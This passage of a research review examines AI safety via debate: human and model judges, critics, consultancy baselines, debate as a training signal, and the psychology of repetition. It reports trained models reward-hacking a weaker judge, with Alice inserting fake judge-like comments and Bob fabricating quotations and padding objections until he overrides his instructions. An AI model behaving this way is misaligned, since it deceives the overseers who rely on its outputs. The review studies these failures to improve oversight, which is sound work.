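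Each debater had to keep to a stance drawn from these general views, so that the two sides would not end up rewording a shared position. In the debate about supersonic aircraft, the honest debater opened with Concorde, which entered service in 1976, and the American ban of 1973, which arose from worries about sonic booms. Its opponent, which had to argue as though no such aircraft worked, replied that the government's research had failed and that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.

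The rule kept the two sides' positions distinct, but it may also have made the false side easier to beat. Without it, a debater on the false side could have admitted that Concorde flew and disputed only what the American government did about it, which a judge would have found harder to catch. The debaters and consultants all followed the rule, so the results can't show how much rewording it prevented.

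Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who consulted a single AI, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The debate result rests on 23 people who changed their answer, 19 from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. In the consultancy group, 34 people changed their answer, 16 from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. The consultancy group also gained more confidence, rising from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, compared with 58 to 68 in the debate group.

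The debate group began below 50%, so it could have improved merely because some of its members guessed again. But if judges who started out right had been as likely to switch as those who started out wrong, only about 14 of the 23 changes would have been corrections. The final accuracy of 57.6% is still modest, and with 92 people it is not clearly better than chance.

Two other groups read and judged debates in the same way before discussing them with others. Before the discussion, their accuracy had risen by 11.0 and 3.8 points, and neither gain was statistically significant alone. Across all three groups, a total of 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Ten points is therefore a better estimate of the gain than the headline sixteen, and the pooled group's final accuracy is clearly above chance.

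The researchers wrote the statements from sources such as NASA, and no experts in these fields checked them. The questions also needed specialised knowledge but little reasoning. For example, a judge who learns that Concorde carried passengers can almost answer one of them. A single fact like this would rarely decide a debate about a long proof or a research plan.

### Where the advantage over consultancy comes from

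An exchange can correct a judge who is wrong or mislead one who is right, and average accuracy combines these two effects. The table shows them separately, using the published figures from both experiments. Each figure is a share of all sessions for Rahman and colleagues, and a share of all judges for the main debate and consultancy groups of Carro and colleagues.

| Judges | Wrong to right, debate | Wrong to right, consultancy | Right to wrong, debate | Right to wrong, consultancy |
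|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | 15.5% | 15.4% | 8.6% | 22.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical | 17.6% | 19.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| Carro and colleagues | 20.7% | 20.0% | 4.3% | 22.5% |

Debate corrected about as many errors as consultancy, and slightly fewer among sceptics. Its advantage came entirely from judges who started out right and stayed right.

Splitting the consultancies by which side the consultant took helps explain why. Among mainstream judges in the COVID-19 experiment who started out wrong, 78% switched to the right answer when they heard only the truth, compared with 43% in a debate, where they heard both sides. Among those who started out right, 61% were misled when they heard only the falsehood, compared with 13% in a debate. The opponent therefore weakened the honest adviser, but weakened the dishonest one far more. This is encouraging for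 Irving and colleagues' idea that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

In both experiments, judges who started with the wrong answer switched about three times as often as those who started with the right one. If the two opposing cases had cancelled each other out and left judges with their first impressions, both groups would have switched at about the same rate, so something in the transcripts evidently helped judges tell the sides apart. This evidence is not conclusive, because people who start with the right answer may have better reasons to keep it, whatever the debaters say.

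Debate also gave judges a more realistic idea of how much they knew. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the truth. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved judges' scores from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy worsened them from 0.266 to 0.335, which is worse than judges would have scored by always saying 50%.

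### More judges, more discussion and related questions

Carro and colleagues report the highest human accuracy when they combined judges' votes. Afterwards, they grouped the answers of people who had read the same debate into 72 sets of three and took the majority answer in each. Group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. After the debate, weighted voting was right for only two more of the 72 groups than majority voting, and a new experiment might not reproduce that advantage.

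Voting gives nobody a new argument, since all three people have read the same text. It helps because their errors partly cancel. If three judges are each right with probability $p$, independently of one another, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

For $p = 0.576$, the accuracy of the main debate group, this is about 61%, close to the observed 62.5%. An overseer who can use several judges can therefore get slightly more accurate judgments from a debate without changing what the debaters say.

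Discussing a debate gives judges new arguments, or at least new wording, but it didn't clearly improve their accuracy. In one condition, small groups of people talked for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, each person discussed the debate with two language models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could be due to chance, and confidence again rose by five points. People had already read six short speeches on a simple question before these discussions, so they may have had little left to learn.

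Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges learned anything they could apply elsewhere. After reading one debate, 89 people answered a different question on the same topic. For instance, someone who had read about the supersonic ban had to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. This is a good test of whether judges gained knowledge, because a judge who had learned that Concorde carried passengers could work out the answer, while preferring one speaker's style would be little help.

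The result was inconclusive. Accuracy was 50.6% on the question asked before the debate and 58.4% on the related question asked afterwards, which is not reliably better than guessing. Carro and colleagues take its similarity to the main condition's 57.6% as a sign that the benefit transfers. But the difference between the two conditions could plausibly be anything from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the data are compatible with full transfer and with none. Part of any change in accuracy could also come from one question being easier than the other.

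### Both arguments but no rebuttal

In these experiments the consultant is wrong half the time, but real assistants are usually right. People know this, so an overseer's main temptation is to accept any answer the system gives. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies of this situation in *Confirmation bias*.

The first had 192 participants, who each answered four questions with two possible answers apiece. The topics were medicine, contract law, evidence law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers told participants that the AI model was usually but not always correct. Its own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Everyone answered alone, then chatted freely with the model, then answered again. Before the chat, half of them also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. Neither argument responded to the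 other.

People who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%. The planned tests showed no significant benefit, and neither group beat the 75% they would have got by accepting the model's answer every time. But the arguments made people less deferential. Between the first judgment and the last, the odds that a typical participant gave to the model's answer grew about threefold in the group with the arguments, compared with about fivefold in the group without them. Those who had read both arguments were also more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, with no matching loss on the others. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this last analysis, so it needs repeating.

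The conversations suggest what helps a person catch a mistaken AI. Participants gave the right answer in 72 cases where the model's own answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had argued for the right answer during the chat. In 40, the participant had drawn out contradictory statements, pieced together information from several lines of questioning, or both. These participants made progress by getting the model to make more claims and comparing them. Recchia and colleagues warn that a model that lied consistently would leave no such contradictions to find.

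Their second study let judges look for evidence themselves. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question and no other AI tools. Everyone saw the model's answer and its explanation. Half also received a prioritized list of model-written questions to investigate. For a translation into Lojban, one suggestion was to check whether one verb means "cry" and another means "scream". When the model was wrong, experts confirmed that at least one suggestion was likely to lead towards the right answer.

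The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. The group with the list did slightly worse in the first wave of participants, but not in the second, who had a bonus for correct answers. Research also made both groups more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Telling people where to look is evidently much less useful than telling them what is there, at least when they expect the AI to be right. A debater who had looked up the two verbs would have told participants what each one means.

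Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model had done better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The extra messages may not have caused the errors, since harder questions may lead to longer conversations. But the pattern fits a simple strategy of answering what you know and otherwise accepting what the model says. People who do this can beat the model without judging any arguments, as long as they know some things it doesn't, but their advantage shrinks as models improve.

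### Telling the ingredients apart

The two conditions in each of these comparisons differ in more than one way. The table lists what judges received in the first condition but not in the second.

| Comparison | Hidden source | Case for the other answer | Rebuttal | More text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: debate or consultancy | No, both could quote it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rahman and colleagues: debate or consultancy | No, both could cite sources | Yes | Yes | Probably, with six speeches instead of three |
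| Carro and colleagues: after or before a debate | No text, but facts that the debaters knew | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carro and colleagues: debate or consultancy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to 600 words instead of 300 |
| Recchia and colleagues: both arguments or none | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Of these experiments, Michael and colleagues' does the best job of ruling out the effect of length, because they gave the consultant as much room as two debaters. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate judges could read twice as many words from the AI as consultancy judges did. But the consultancy judges could ask questions while the debate judges only read, so the comparison doesn't favour debate in every respect.

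Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Debate's advantage was in protecting judges from being misled, and a consultant arguing for a falsehood would hardly do that by saying more. The opposing case is a better explanation. A debate always gives the judge some argument for the truth, which a dishonest consultant does not. This alone could account for most of the difference between the two formats, even if the rebuttals had no effect.

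Only the first study by Recchia and colleagues gave people an opposing case without a rebuttal. The opposing case made participants less deferential but hardly more accurate overall. However, participants in both conditions could question the model, so those without the written arguments could still ask for the other side. A cleaner test would compare a full debate with double consultancy, in which two consultants argue for opposite answers and never reply to each other, at the same total length. According to Recchia and colleagues, Samuel Arnesen and colleagues found in 2024 that double consultancy was the strongest of the baselines they compared with debate. If human judges did as well with double consultancy as with debate, the benefit would come from hearing both sides, and the back-and-forth that Irving and colleagues considered essential would add little.

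Asking judges for a verdict after every turn would also help. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. recorded judges' answers only before and after the exchange, so nobody can tell whether judges made up their minds after the opening statements or after the last rebuttal. To measure the value of a hidden source, researchers could show one group only the quotations from a debate, without the surrounding argument.

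Even a carefully matched comparison would not show that a change of verdict came from new information, because presentation alone can change verdicts. In an experiment with 369 participants, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*) found that changing how one side presented its case moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, although the underlying evidence stayed the same.

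Knowing which kinds of argument the judges heard would narrow the explanations further. Rahman and colleagues came closest to recording this. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash look for eleven persuasion strategies that other researchers had listed for talking people out of conspiracy theories. The most common was "conflicting evidence", or facts that directly contradict a claim. Both models found it in about 67% of debates, compared with 43% to 56% of consultancies. Pointing out inconsistencies or fallacies was rare, but more common in debates (7% to 8%) than in consultancies (at most 3%). Appeals to emotion and attempts to build rapport hardly occurred in either.

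These figures suggest that having an opponent leads to more contradiction. They are approximate, since the two models' ratings correlated only moderately (between 0.56 and 0.68, depending on the strategy). The strategies are also much broader than argumentation schemes. Debaters who cite a virologist, give an infection rate or describe an outbreak in a restaurant may all be presenting conflicting evidence, but a judge would have to ask each of them a different critical question. A debater who presents the same contradictory fact in three successive rounds also gets the same label as one who presents three different facts.

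## Critique, model judges and debate as a training signal

A critic gives the judge little more than an objection, so critique is the simplest setting for seeing what a second model contributes. With model judges, researchers can run thousands of these exchanges and train the debaters on the verdicts. A single good objection often helps these judges a great deal, but training also teaches critics to win in other ways.

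### Critics and critical questions

In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues had models criticise summaries, and in 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues had them criticise computer code. The critiques helped people find flaws, but the critics also reported flaws that didn't exist, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models are better critics but write answers that are harder to criticise, so finding flaws can become harder even as critics improve.

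Later work has tried to show critics where to look for weaknesses in an argument. In critical-question generation, a system applies the critical questions for an argument's scheme to that argument. In a 2025 shared task, teams competed on the same set of short speeches from political debates. For each of 34 test speeches, a system had to write three questions that could challenge an argument in the speech.

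*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition's winning entry, in which one language model proposes questions and another picks the best three. In the final scoring, 67.6% of the questions were useful. Using schemes alone didn't help in development tests. When the prompts didn't mention schemes, 57.7% of the selected questions were useful, compared with 56.5% when the prompts named the speech's schemes and gave the standard questions. Pooling questions written both ways gave 62.4%, but with only 79 speeches the improvement could be due to chance.

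Choosing good questions was harder than writing them. Favero and colleagues generated eight questions per speech, usually including three good ones. A perfect selector would have scored 93.5%, but the selecting model scored 59.3%, barely better than random choice at 55.9%. A judge who receives a long list of objections has the same difficulty picking out the good ones.

The contest also shows why novelty is hard to score automatically. A program gave each question the label of the closest match on a list people had already labelled. A question unlike any on the list got no credit until a person read it. The winning team's best automatic score was 50.0%, so most of its unmatched questions must have been useful. A scorer that rewards resemblance to known objections would have given them no credit.

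Henselmans and colleagues also make the model answer critical questions about its own argument. Nine models responded to 200 moral dilemmas that have no agreed solution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the main argumentation scheme in each response and adapted that scheme's critical questions to the people and stakes involved. The original model answered them, and two judge models scored whether its claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support its conclusion. The method needs no answer key, which makes it attractive for overseeing work that nobody can fully check.

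The models' answers were almost always relevant. About 18% of the scored defences failed on at least one criterion, mostly because they gave too little support, and two of the nine models produced two-thirds of the failures. Weak defences contained more hedging, but only 2.1% of all defences contradicted or abandoned the original argument. Questioning therefore led models to narrow their claims more often than to drop them. This helps a judge, because a claim that holds only under certain conditions is weaker than it first seemed. But the scoring can't separate sensible qualifications from evasions.

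The researchers also compared the reasoning that each model produced before its verdict with the justification it gave afterwards. The two used different schemes in 20% to 42% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Part of this may be labelling error, because a single model assigned all the labels. If that model labelled 90% of the texts correctly and its errors were independent, almost a fifth of the pairs would differ even if no scheme ever changed. But random errors don't easily explain why argument from consequences rose from about 8% of the reasoning to 16% of the justifications.

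A critique can ask a very familiar question and still tell the judge something new. In one of Elasky and colleagues' programming tasks, a model wrote a program that takes a number $n$ and computes how many points on a grid someone must block. The critic objected that the program fails when $n$ is zero, where the correct answer is 1. Reviewers routinely ask whether code works in the smallest case, and Walton's schemes have a similar question about exceptions to a rule. The objection still told the judge which case to run and what the result should be. It was a new claim that needed no new evidence, because the judge could already read the program. (The critic said that the program prints 0, when in fact it prints 4, but both are wrong.)

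### What a critic adds for a model judge

Earlier results gave reason to doubt that critics would help a judge who can see everything. According to Elasky and colleagues' review, debate's advantage on questions about a hidden text shrinks when the judge can read the text, so some of that advantage probably came from new evidence rather than better reasoning. They therefore let the judge see everything in their own tests, which used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids.

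One model, the proposer, gave an answer. A second copy of the model, the critic, examined the answer and said whether it agreed. Both then made two speeches, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Neither debater had to argue for an answer it considered wrong, but neither could change position during the debate. In consultancy, the proposer defended its answer alone. The researchers also ran versions without speeches, in which the judge saw either the answer alone or the answer and the critic's first message.

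They scored the judges by macro-F1, which here is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. The table shows the changes in points on a 100-point scale.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critique to the answer alone | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +18.5 | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +17.7 | +14.0 |
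| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +14.0 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | −1.6 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | +2.3 | −0.2 |

The gains for the first three pairs are statistically reliable, but the changes for the other two could be due to chance. Debate improved on consultancy mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. With the Gemini models, for example, wrongly accepted answers fell from 18.3% of all verdicts to 8.3%. Debate protected people from false arguments in much the same way.

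On the puzzles, a proposer's defence of its own answer helped judges recognise correct answers they would otherwise have rejected, but it also led them to accept more wrong ones. Adding a second consultant, which solved the problem independently and defended its own answer, didn't reliably help judges on the programming problems, and it made the smallest judge's verdicts worse. Extra text that raised no objection therefore didn't help judges in the way a critic did.

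### Does the judge use the argument?

In the three successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict with and without the speeches that followed the critic's first message in 94% to 99% of cases. Elasky and colleagues call this first message the critic's "stance", but in the transcripts they published it is a full critique with test cases and worked checks, not just "agree" or "disagree". Their experiment therefore compares one critique with a longer exchange, and doesn't separate the effect of the critic's verdict from that of its argument.

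Accuracy alone can't show whether a judge used the critic's argument or just copied its verdict. The Qwen3.5-35B judge scored 0.846 after reading the critique. Based on the critic's published error rates, a judge that copied its verdict every time would have scored about 0.86, so the Qwen judge could have done just as well by ignoring the argument. To find out what the argument adds, the researchers would have to show some judges only the word "agree" or "disagree".

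Two published transcripts suggest that the argument can matter. In one, a program had to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes sum to a given total. That total can't be less than $2n-1$, but the program rejected only totals below $n$. The critic tried five inputs, wrongly passed an impossible one, and endorsed the program. The judge pointed out the critic's mistake, tested three nodes with a total of 3, and found that the program returned a tree with a total of 5. In the other transcript, the critic considered an objection to a puzzle answer, dropped it, and agreed with the answer. The judge took up the dropped objection and rejected the answer.

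A judge that copied the critic would have been wrong both times. These transcripts are illustrations the researchers chose, so they don't show how often this happens. In the first, the rules also kept the critic's most useful claim out of its argument. While preparing its speech, the critic worked out the correct limit of $2n-1$, but it defended the program anyway because its instructions forbade it to change position.

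### Judges that check and judges that summarise

The objection about $n = 0$ was new and correct, but it didn't persuade its judge, gpt-oss-20B, because the judge didn't check it. The judge wrote a table of test cases in which the program had a special rule for zero, though it has none, and accepted the answer with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues found this pattern in both unsuccessful pairs. They had Claude Opus review a sample of transcripts and record whether the judge did any checking of its own. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had checked the answer 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. It seems to have relied on the critic instead of checking for itself. The three successful judges nearly always checked, with or without a critic. No person verified Claude Opus's labels, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain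 a difference this large.

The critics in the unsuccessful pairs were also no better than their judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the critics in the other pairs were clearly better than theirs. Both conditions failed in the same pairs, so five pairs can't show which condition matters more.

Changing the judge shows how far the value of a critique depends on who reads it. The researchers gave the Qwen3.5-122B transcripts to a judge as large as the debaters and got these macro-F1 scores:

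| What the judge saw | Qwen3.5-35B as judge | Qwen3.5-122B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| The answer and the proposer's defence | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| The answer and the critique | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| The answer, the critique and all speeches | 0.833 | 0.837 |

The larger judge could find most of the errors without help, so the same critiques gave it less new information. Part of the smaller judge's gain also came from its instructions. With a simpler prompt, it did better in consultancy, and debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

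Critics therefore seem most useful to judges of middling ability, who can check an objection but not think of it themselves. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later account that adds mathematics problems, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that debate helps only judges above some level of capability. A reader pointed out that every judge came from the same model family as its debaters. A related critic may be easier for the judge to follow, but it may also share the judge's blind spots. The researchers thought shared blind spots were more likely and planned to test judges with debaters from other model families.

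The later speeches changed 132 of the 988 verdicts from the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, 104 of them from rejecting an answer to accepting it, but its error rate hardly changed. Counting changed verdicts would therefore overstate how much the speeches helped this judge.

### Model judges of debates with assigned sides

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates about science and technology to model judges, and the models gained less than the people did. Among five commercial models, only GPT-5.2 did reliably better with debate, rising from 84.9% to 90.4%. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o changed by three points or less, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which may be due to chance. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

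The comparison with people is imperfect because the commercial models were already right 85% to 93% of the time before reading the debate, while the people in the main debate condition started at 41%. A judge who already knows that Concorde carried passengers learns little from an honest debater who mentions it, but a dishonest one can still mislead that judge. These results may therefore reflect what the judges knew in advance more than how well they weigh arguments.

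The researchers imitated mistaken people by instructing some model judges to hold a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the accuracy of these judges from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. A judge that disregards a good argument may only be following its instructions, so it is a poor stand-in for a person who sincerely holds a false belief.

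Discussion among the judges helped only when the judges differed from one another. Panels of seven drawn from five different models, each judge with its own persona, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% when they discussed the debate. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. We would expect this if copies of one model had little new information to exchange, although conformity also played a part. In panels of three copies that had to agree, more than half of the judges in the minority switched to the majority's view.

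### Training debaters against a judge

What wins a debate matters more in training, because the model will learn to do it. In 2024 Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained models to debate questions about stories by having them compete against each other, and judges became more accurate as a result. Each debater still had to argue for an assigned answer.

More recent experiments let one model answer freely and train another to criticise it. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) replaced training with a method that takes less compute. They generated up to 20 answers to each coding question and kept the one their judge rated highest. Without a critic, this made answers more convincing but less accurate. A round of criticism removed the effect, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. They used only ten questions, so the experiment is more a demonstration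 than a measurement.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) carried out full training of a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. Reward hacking means exploiting a judge's mistakes to score well without doing the task properly. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts provide the reward. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. The trained model solved each problem as Alice and criticised the solution as Bob. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour and Bob's was the rest, so neither reward depended on the true answer.

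Without Bob, Alice soon learned to deceive the judge. She inserted comments made to look like the judge's own or Bob's, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell.

With Bob, the judge remained good at telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% with direct rewards for correct answers. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more in practice because nobody would know when to stop training on a task without an answer key.

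Bob learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify, which was useful to the judge. He also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a "number" had to be real or could be complex. Both kinds of objection can be new, but the quibbles rarely bear on whether the answer is right. Early in training Bob often conceded that a solution was correct, as instructed, but later he almost never did, because the reward for beating Alice had overridden his instructions.

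Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fifty words. Bob began to invent quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply now raised her accuracy nearly to the level she had reached with the ordinary judge and no reply. In preliminary tests with the ordinary judge, a reply had made no difference. The reply probably helped with the weaker judge because a judge that doesn't check quotations needs someone to point out the false ones. Alice did not always argue well in her replies, using capital letters and accusing Bob of misconduct.

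Early experiments suggest that a critic that doesn't learn is not enough. Training with one went no better than training without a critic, perhaps because Alice found errors that the critic always missed. Elasky and colleagues advise using a single independent critique, but their advice is for judging finished answers, and they say it may not carry over to training.

According to Kenton and colleagues, Lennie Wells and colleagues (2026) got worse results when they trained models on mathematics in much the same way. Accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge became easier to fool. Kenton and colleagues note that Wells's model could already solve most of its problems before training, whereas theirs still had room to improve. Their own critic, Bob, did something similar when they set no word limit. Bob's critiques grew much longer and won on almost every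 problem. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but it also leaves little room to explain a subtle error.

### What training favours when the judge counts arguments

Length can win even against a judge who is hard to fool. Suppose Alice's solution is correct, and each groundless objection has an independent 5% chance of persuading the judge. If Bob makes $k$ of them, he wins with probability

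$$1 - 0.95^k.$$

Bob wins 5% of the time with one objection, 23% with five, and 64% with twenty. He isn't penalized for objections that fail, so training pushes him towards making twenty. The long critiques in Kenton and colleagues' experiment may have worked this way, but the researchers reported the critiques' length, not how many arguments they contained.

A judge who gave credit for each argument, regardless of content, would make this worse. A debater could earn more by dividing one reason into several than by finding a better one. For example, a debater could get credit for John Mauro's flow rate for old glass three times: as expert opinion, as a failed prediction and as an analogy with another slow-moving material. An honest debater with a single decisive fact would lose to an opponent who did this, and the reward would stop depending on who was right. Counting schemes would therefore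 be a poor way to reward debaters, though it may help researchers describe debates.

Such habits would probably spread quickly. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. They suggest that a judge makes the same mistakes on many questions, while each mathematical problem needs its own solution. A good objection also has to fit the particular answer, so a critic trained by a careless judge might end up making stock objections to every answer and telling the judge less and less about the one at hand.

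Elasky and colleagues propose rewarding critics for checks that the judge can carry out, such as running a program on a specific input that makes it fail. An objection like the one about $n = 0$ would then receive more reward than twenty vague doubts. Much still depends on the judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with rewards based on the truth. He learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well, but when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly.

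## Whether more arguments, or repeated ones, move people

Padding a case helps a debater only if it persuades the judge. For decades, psychologists have studied whether padding persuades people, mostly using written or recorded messages instead of debates. It often does, especially when people have little reason to think hard.

Repetition, additional arguments and independent sources can each make a claim more convincing, and their effects are easy to confuse. Suppose a friend tells you three times that a restaurant is good. You may believe it more just because the idea has become familiar. If the friend instead praises the food, the prices and the quiet, you have three arguments, though all rest on one person's word. If three friends who ate there on different nights each recommend it, you have independent support, and one friend's bad judgement is less likely to mislead you.

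### Hearing the same claim again

People rate a statement as truer if they have come across it before, even once, which psychologists call the illusion of truth. *The Impact of Repetition-Induced Familiarity on Agreement With Weak and Strong Arguments* (Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques, 2009) describes the original 1977 experiment, in which people guessed whether statements such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals" were true. A week later, they rated the statements they had already seen as truer than new ones, whether or not the statements were true.

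Knowing that a speaker lies doesn't fully protect listeners from believing what they say. In a 1992 experiment by Ian Begg and colleagues, people heard statements from a man who always lied and a woman who always told the truth. Those who remembered the source trusted the man's statements less than the woman's. Overall, though, people rated even the false statements they had heard as truer than new ones. This is a concern for debates with assigned sides, where the judge knows that one debater is defending a falsehood.

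Moons and colleagues tested whether careful reading removes the effect of repetition. They showed 39 students arguments for introducing comprehensive exams, an unpopular idea. Some students believed that their own university was considering the exams, others that a distant one was. Each student saw four weak or four strong arguments for six seconds apiece, then rated their agreement with those four and four new ones on a seven-point scale. Students who thought the exams were for a distant university agreed more with the repeated arguments than the new ones (4.57 against 3.78 on average), and repetition increased agreement about as much for weak arguments as for strong ones. Students who thought the exams were for their own university also agreed more with strong arguments they had seen before (5.17 against 4.32), but repetition did not increase their agreement with weak ones (3.20 against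 3.34).

Those figures are rough because each group had about ten people, but two further experiments also found that repetition helped both weak and strong arguments when people paid little attention. The students rated each argument, not the exams themselves. A judge could likewise find a repeated premise more agreeable and still decide against the debater.

John Cacioppo and Richard Petty tested whole messages in 1979. According to Florida International University's *What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?*, 193 students heard a recording in favour of more university funding one, three or five times. Agreement was higher after three hearings than after one, but the gain was gone after five. Unfavourable thoughts fell and then rose. The number of arguments students could recall barely correlated with how far their opinions moved, so learning more of the message doesn't explain the change.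 Cacioppo and Petty thought that a few repetitions gave students time to appreciate the strength of the arguments, and that further ones bored or annoyed them.

If that is right, some repetition is useful. A judge who didn't follow a difficult argument the first time may properly be persuaded by it the second time. But the listener has to use the extra time to think about the argument. In *The effects of personal relevance and repetition on persuasive processing*, Claypool, Mackie and colleagues (2004) found that repetition made people more sensitive to the difference between strong and weak arguments when the topic mattered to them, and less sensitive when it didn't. Repetition should therefore help a conscientious judge tell strong arguments from weak ones, but it may come to have the opposite effect on someone paid to read twenty transcripts in a day.

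### One voice or several

Repetition can also make an opinion seem popular. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, gave students comments from invented discussions and asked how much support an opinion had in the wider group. Students read one comment, three from the same person, or three from three people. In one experiment, the comments differed only in wording, and all argued that New Jersey should preserve open space because people need somewhere for outdoor recreation.

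| What participants estimated or recommended | One comment | Three comments, one person | Three comments, three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of New Jersey homeowners in favour of open space | 57% | 66% | 72% |
| Likelihood of advising Napster to hire a chief executive from outside (1–7) | 3.45 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| Princeton students' support for professional schools, asked at once (1–7) | 3.83 | 3.48 | 3.96 |
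| The same, asked after five minutes (1–7) | 3.55 | 4.37 | 4.66 |

Weaver and colleagues report that one person speaking three times had, on average, 90% of the influence of three people. That figure seems to compare raw estimates, but readers would have given most of each estimate after a single comment. Compared with one comment, one homeowner repeating an opinion raised the estimate by nine percentage points, and three homeowners raised it by fifteen. Repetition by one person therefore had about 60% of the effect of three people, which is still far more than it should have had.

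In another experiment, 305 students read an email from a member of a fictitious Belgian party who wanted a more moderate policy. Some saw the email three times on the same page, as if the software had malfunctioned. Those students estimated that 44% of the party agreed, compared with 38% among those who saw it once. The difference remained among students who knew they had read three copies of one message, so misremembering doesn't explain the effect of repetition.

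Weaver and colleagues attribute the effect to familiarity. Students who had read three comments about open space were quicker to recognise related words such as "tree" and "nature". But allowing for this faster recognition reduced the standardised coefficient only from 0.17 to 0.14, so something else probably contributes to the effect.

Prior knowledge helps readers discount repetition, at least for a while. When the repeated plea for moderation on abortion came from a member of the Republican Party, whose position students knew, their estimates of its support didn't rise. Princeton students knew that most of their fellow students opposed professional schools. Repetition didn't affect those who answered at once, but it did affect those who spent five minutes reading an unrelated article before answering. A judge who returns to a transcript after a break could be more vulnerable to repetition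 than one who decides immediately.

A debate judge, however, has to decide whether an opinion is true, not how popular it is. Weaver and colleagues note that Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty got a different result in 1981 when they measured people's own opinions. Three arguments from one fellow student persuaded readers no more than one did. Repetition may therefore change what people think others believe more easily than what they believe themselves.

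### Reports that share a source

The readers in Weaver and colleagues' study could see that one person was speaking. In ordinary life it is often harder to see that sources overlap, as when one reporter relies on another or two experts use the same data. Treating such reports as independent is called correlation neglect.

Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann studied how people treat repeated information in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Participants estimated an unknown number from computer-generated readings. One group saw four independent readings. Another saw the first reading and three averages, each combining the first reading with one of the others. Both groups had the same information, because the second could work out the other three readings with simple arithmetic.

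Suppose the first reading is 100 and the other three are each 20. The average of all four is 40. The second group would see 100, 60, 60 and 60, which average 70. Someone who simply averages these reports gives the first reading 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%.

Many participants made this mistake, though others came close to the right answer. Most of them could have done the arithmetic, but they approached the problem in the wrong way. Their estimates improved greatly when the experimenters drew attention to the underlying readings.

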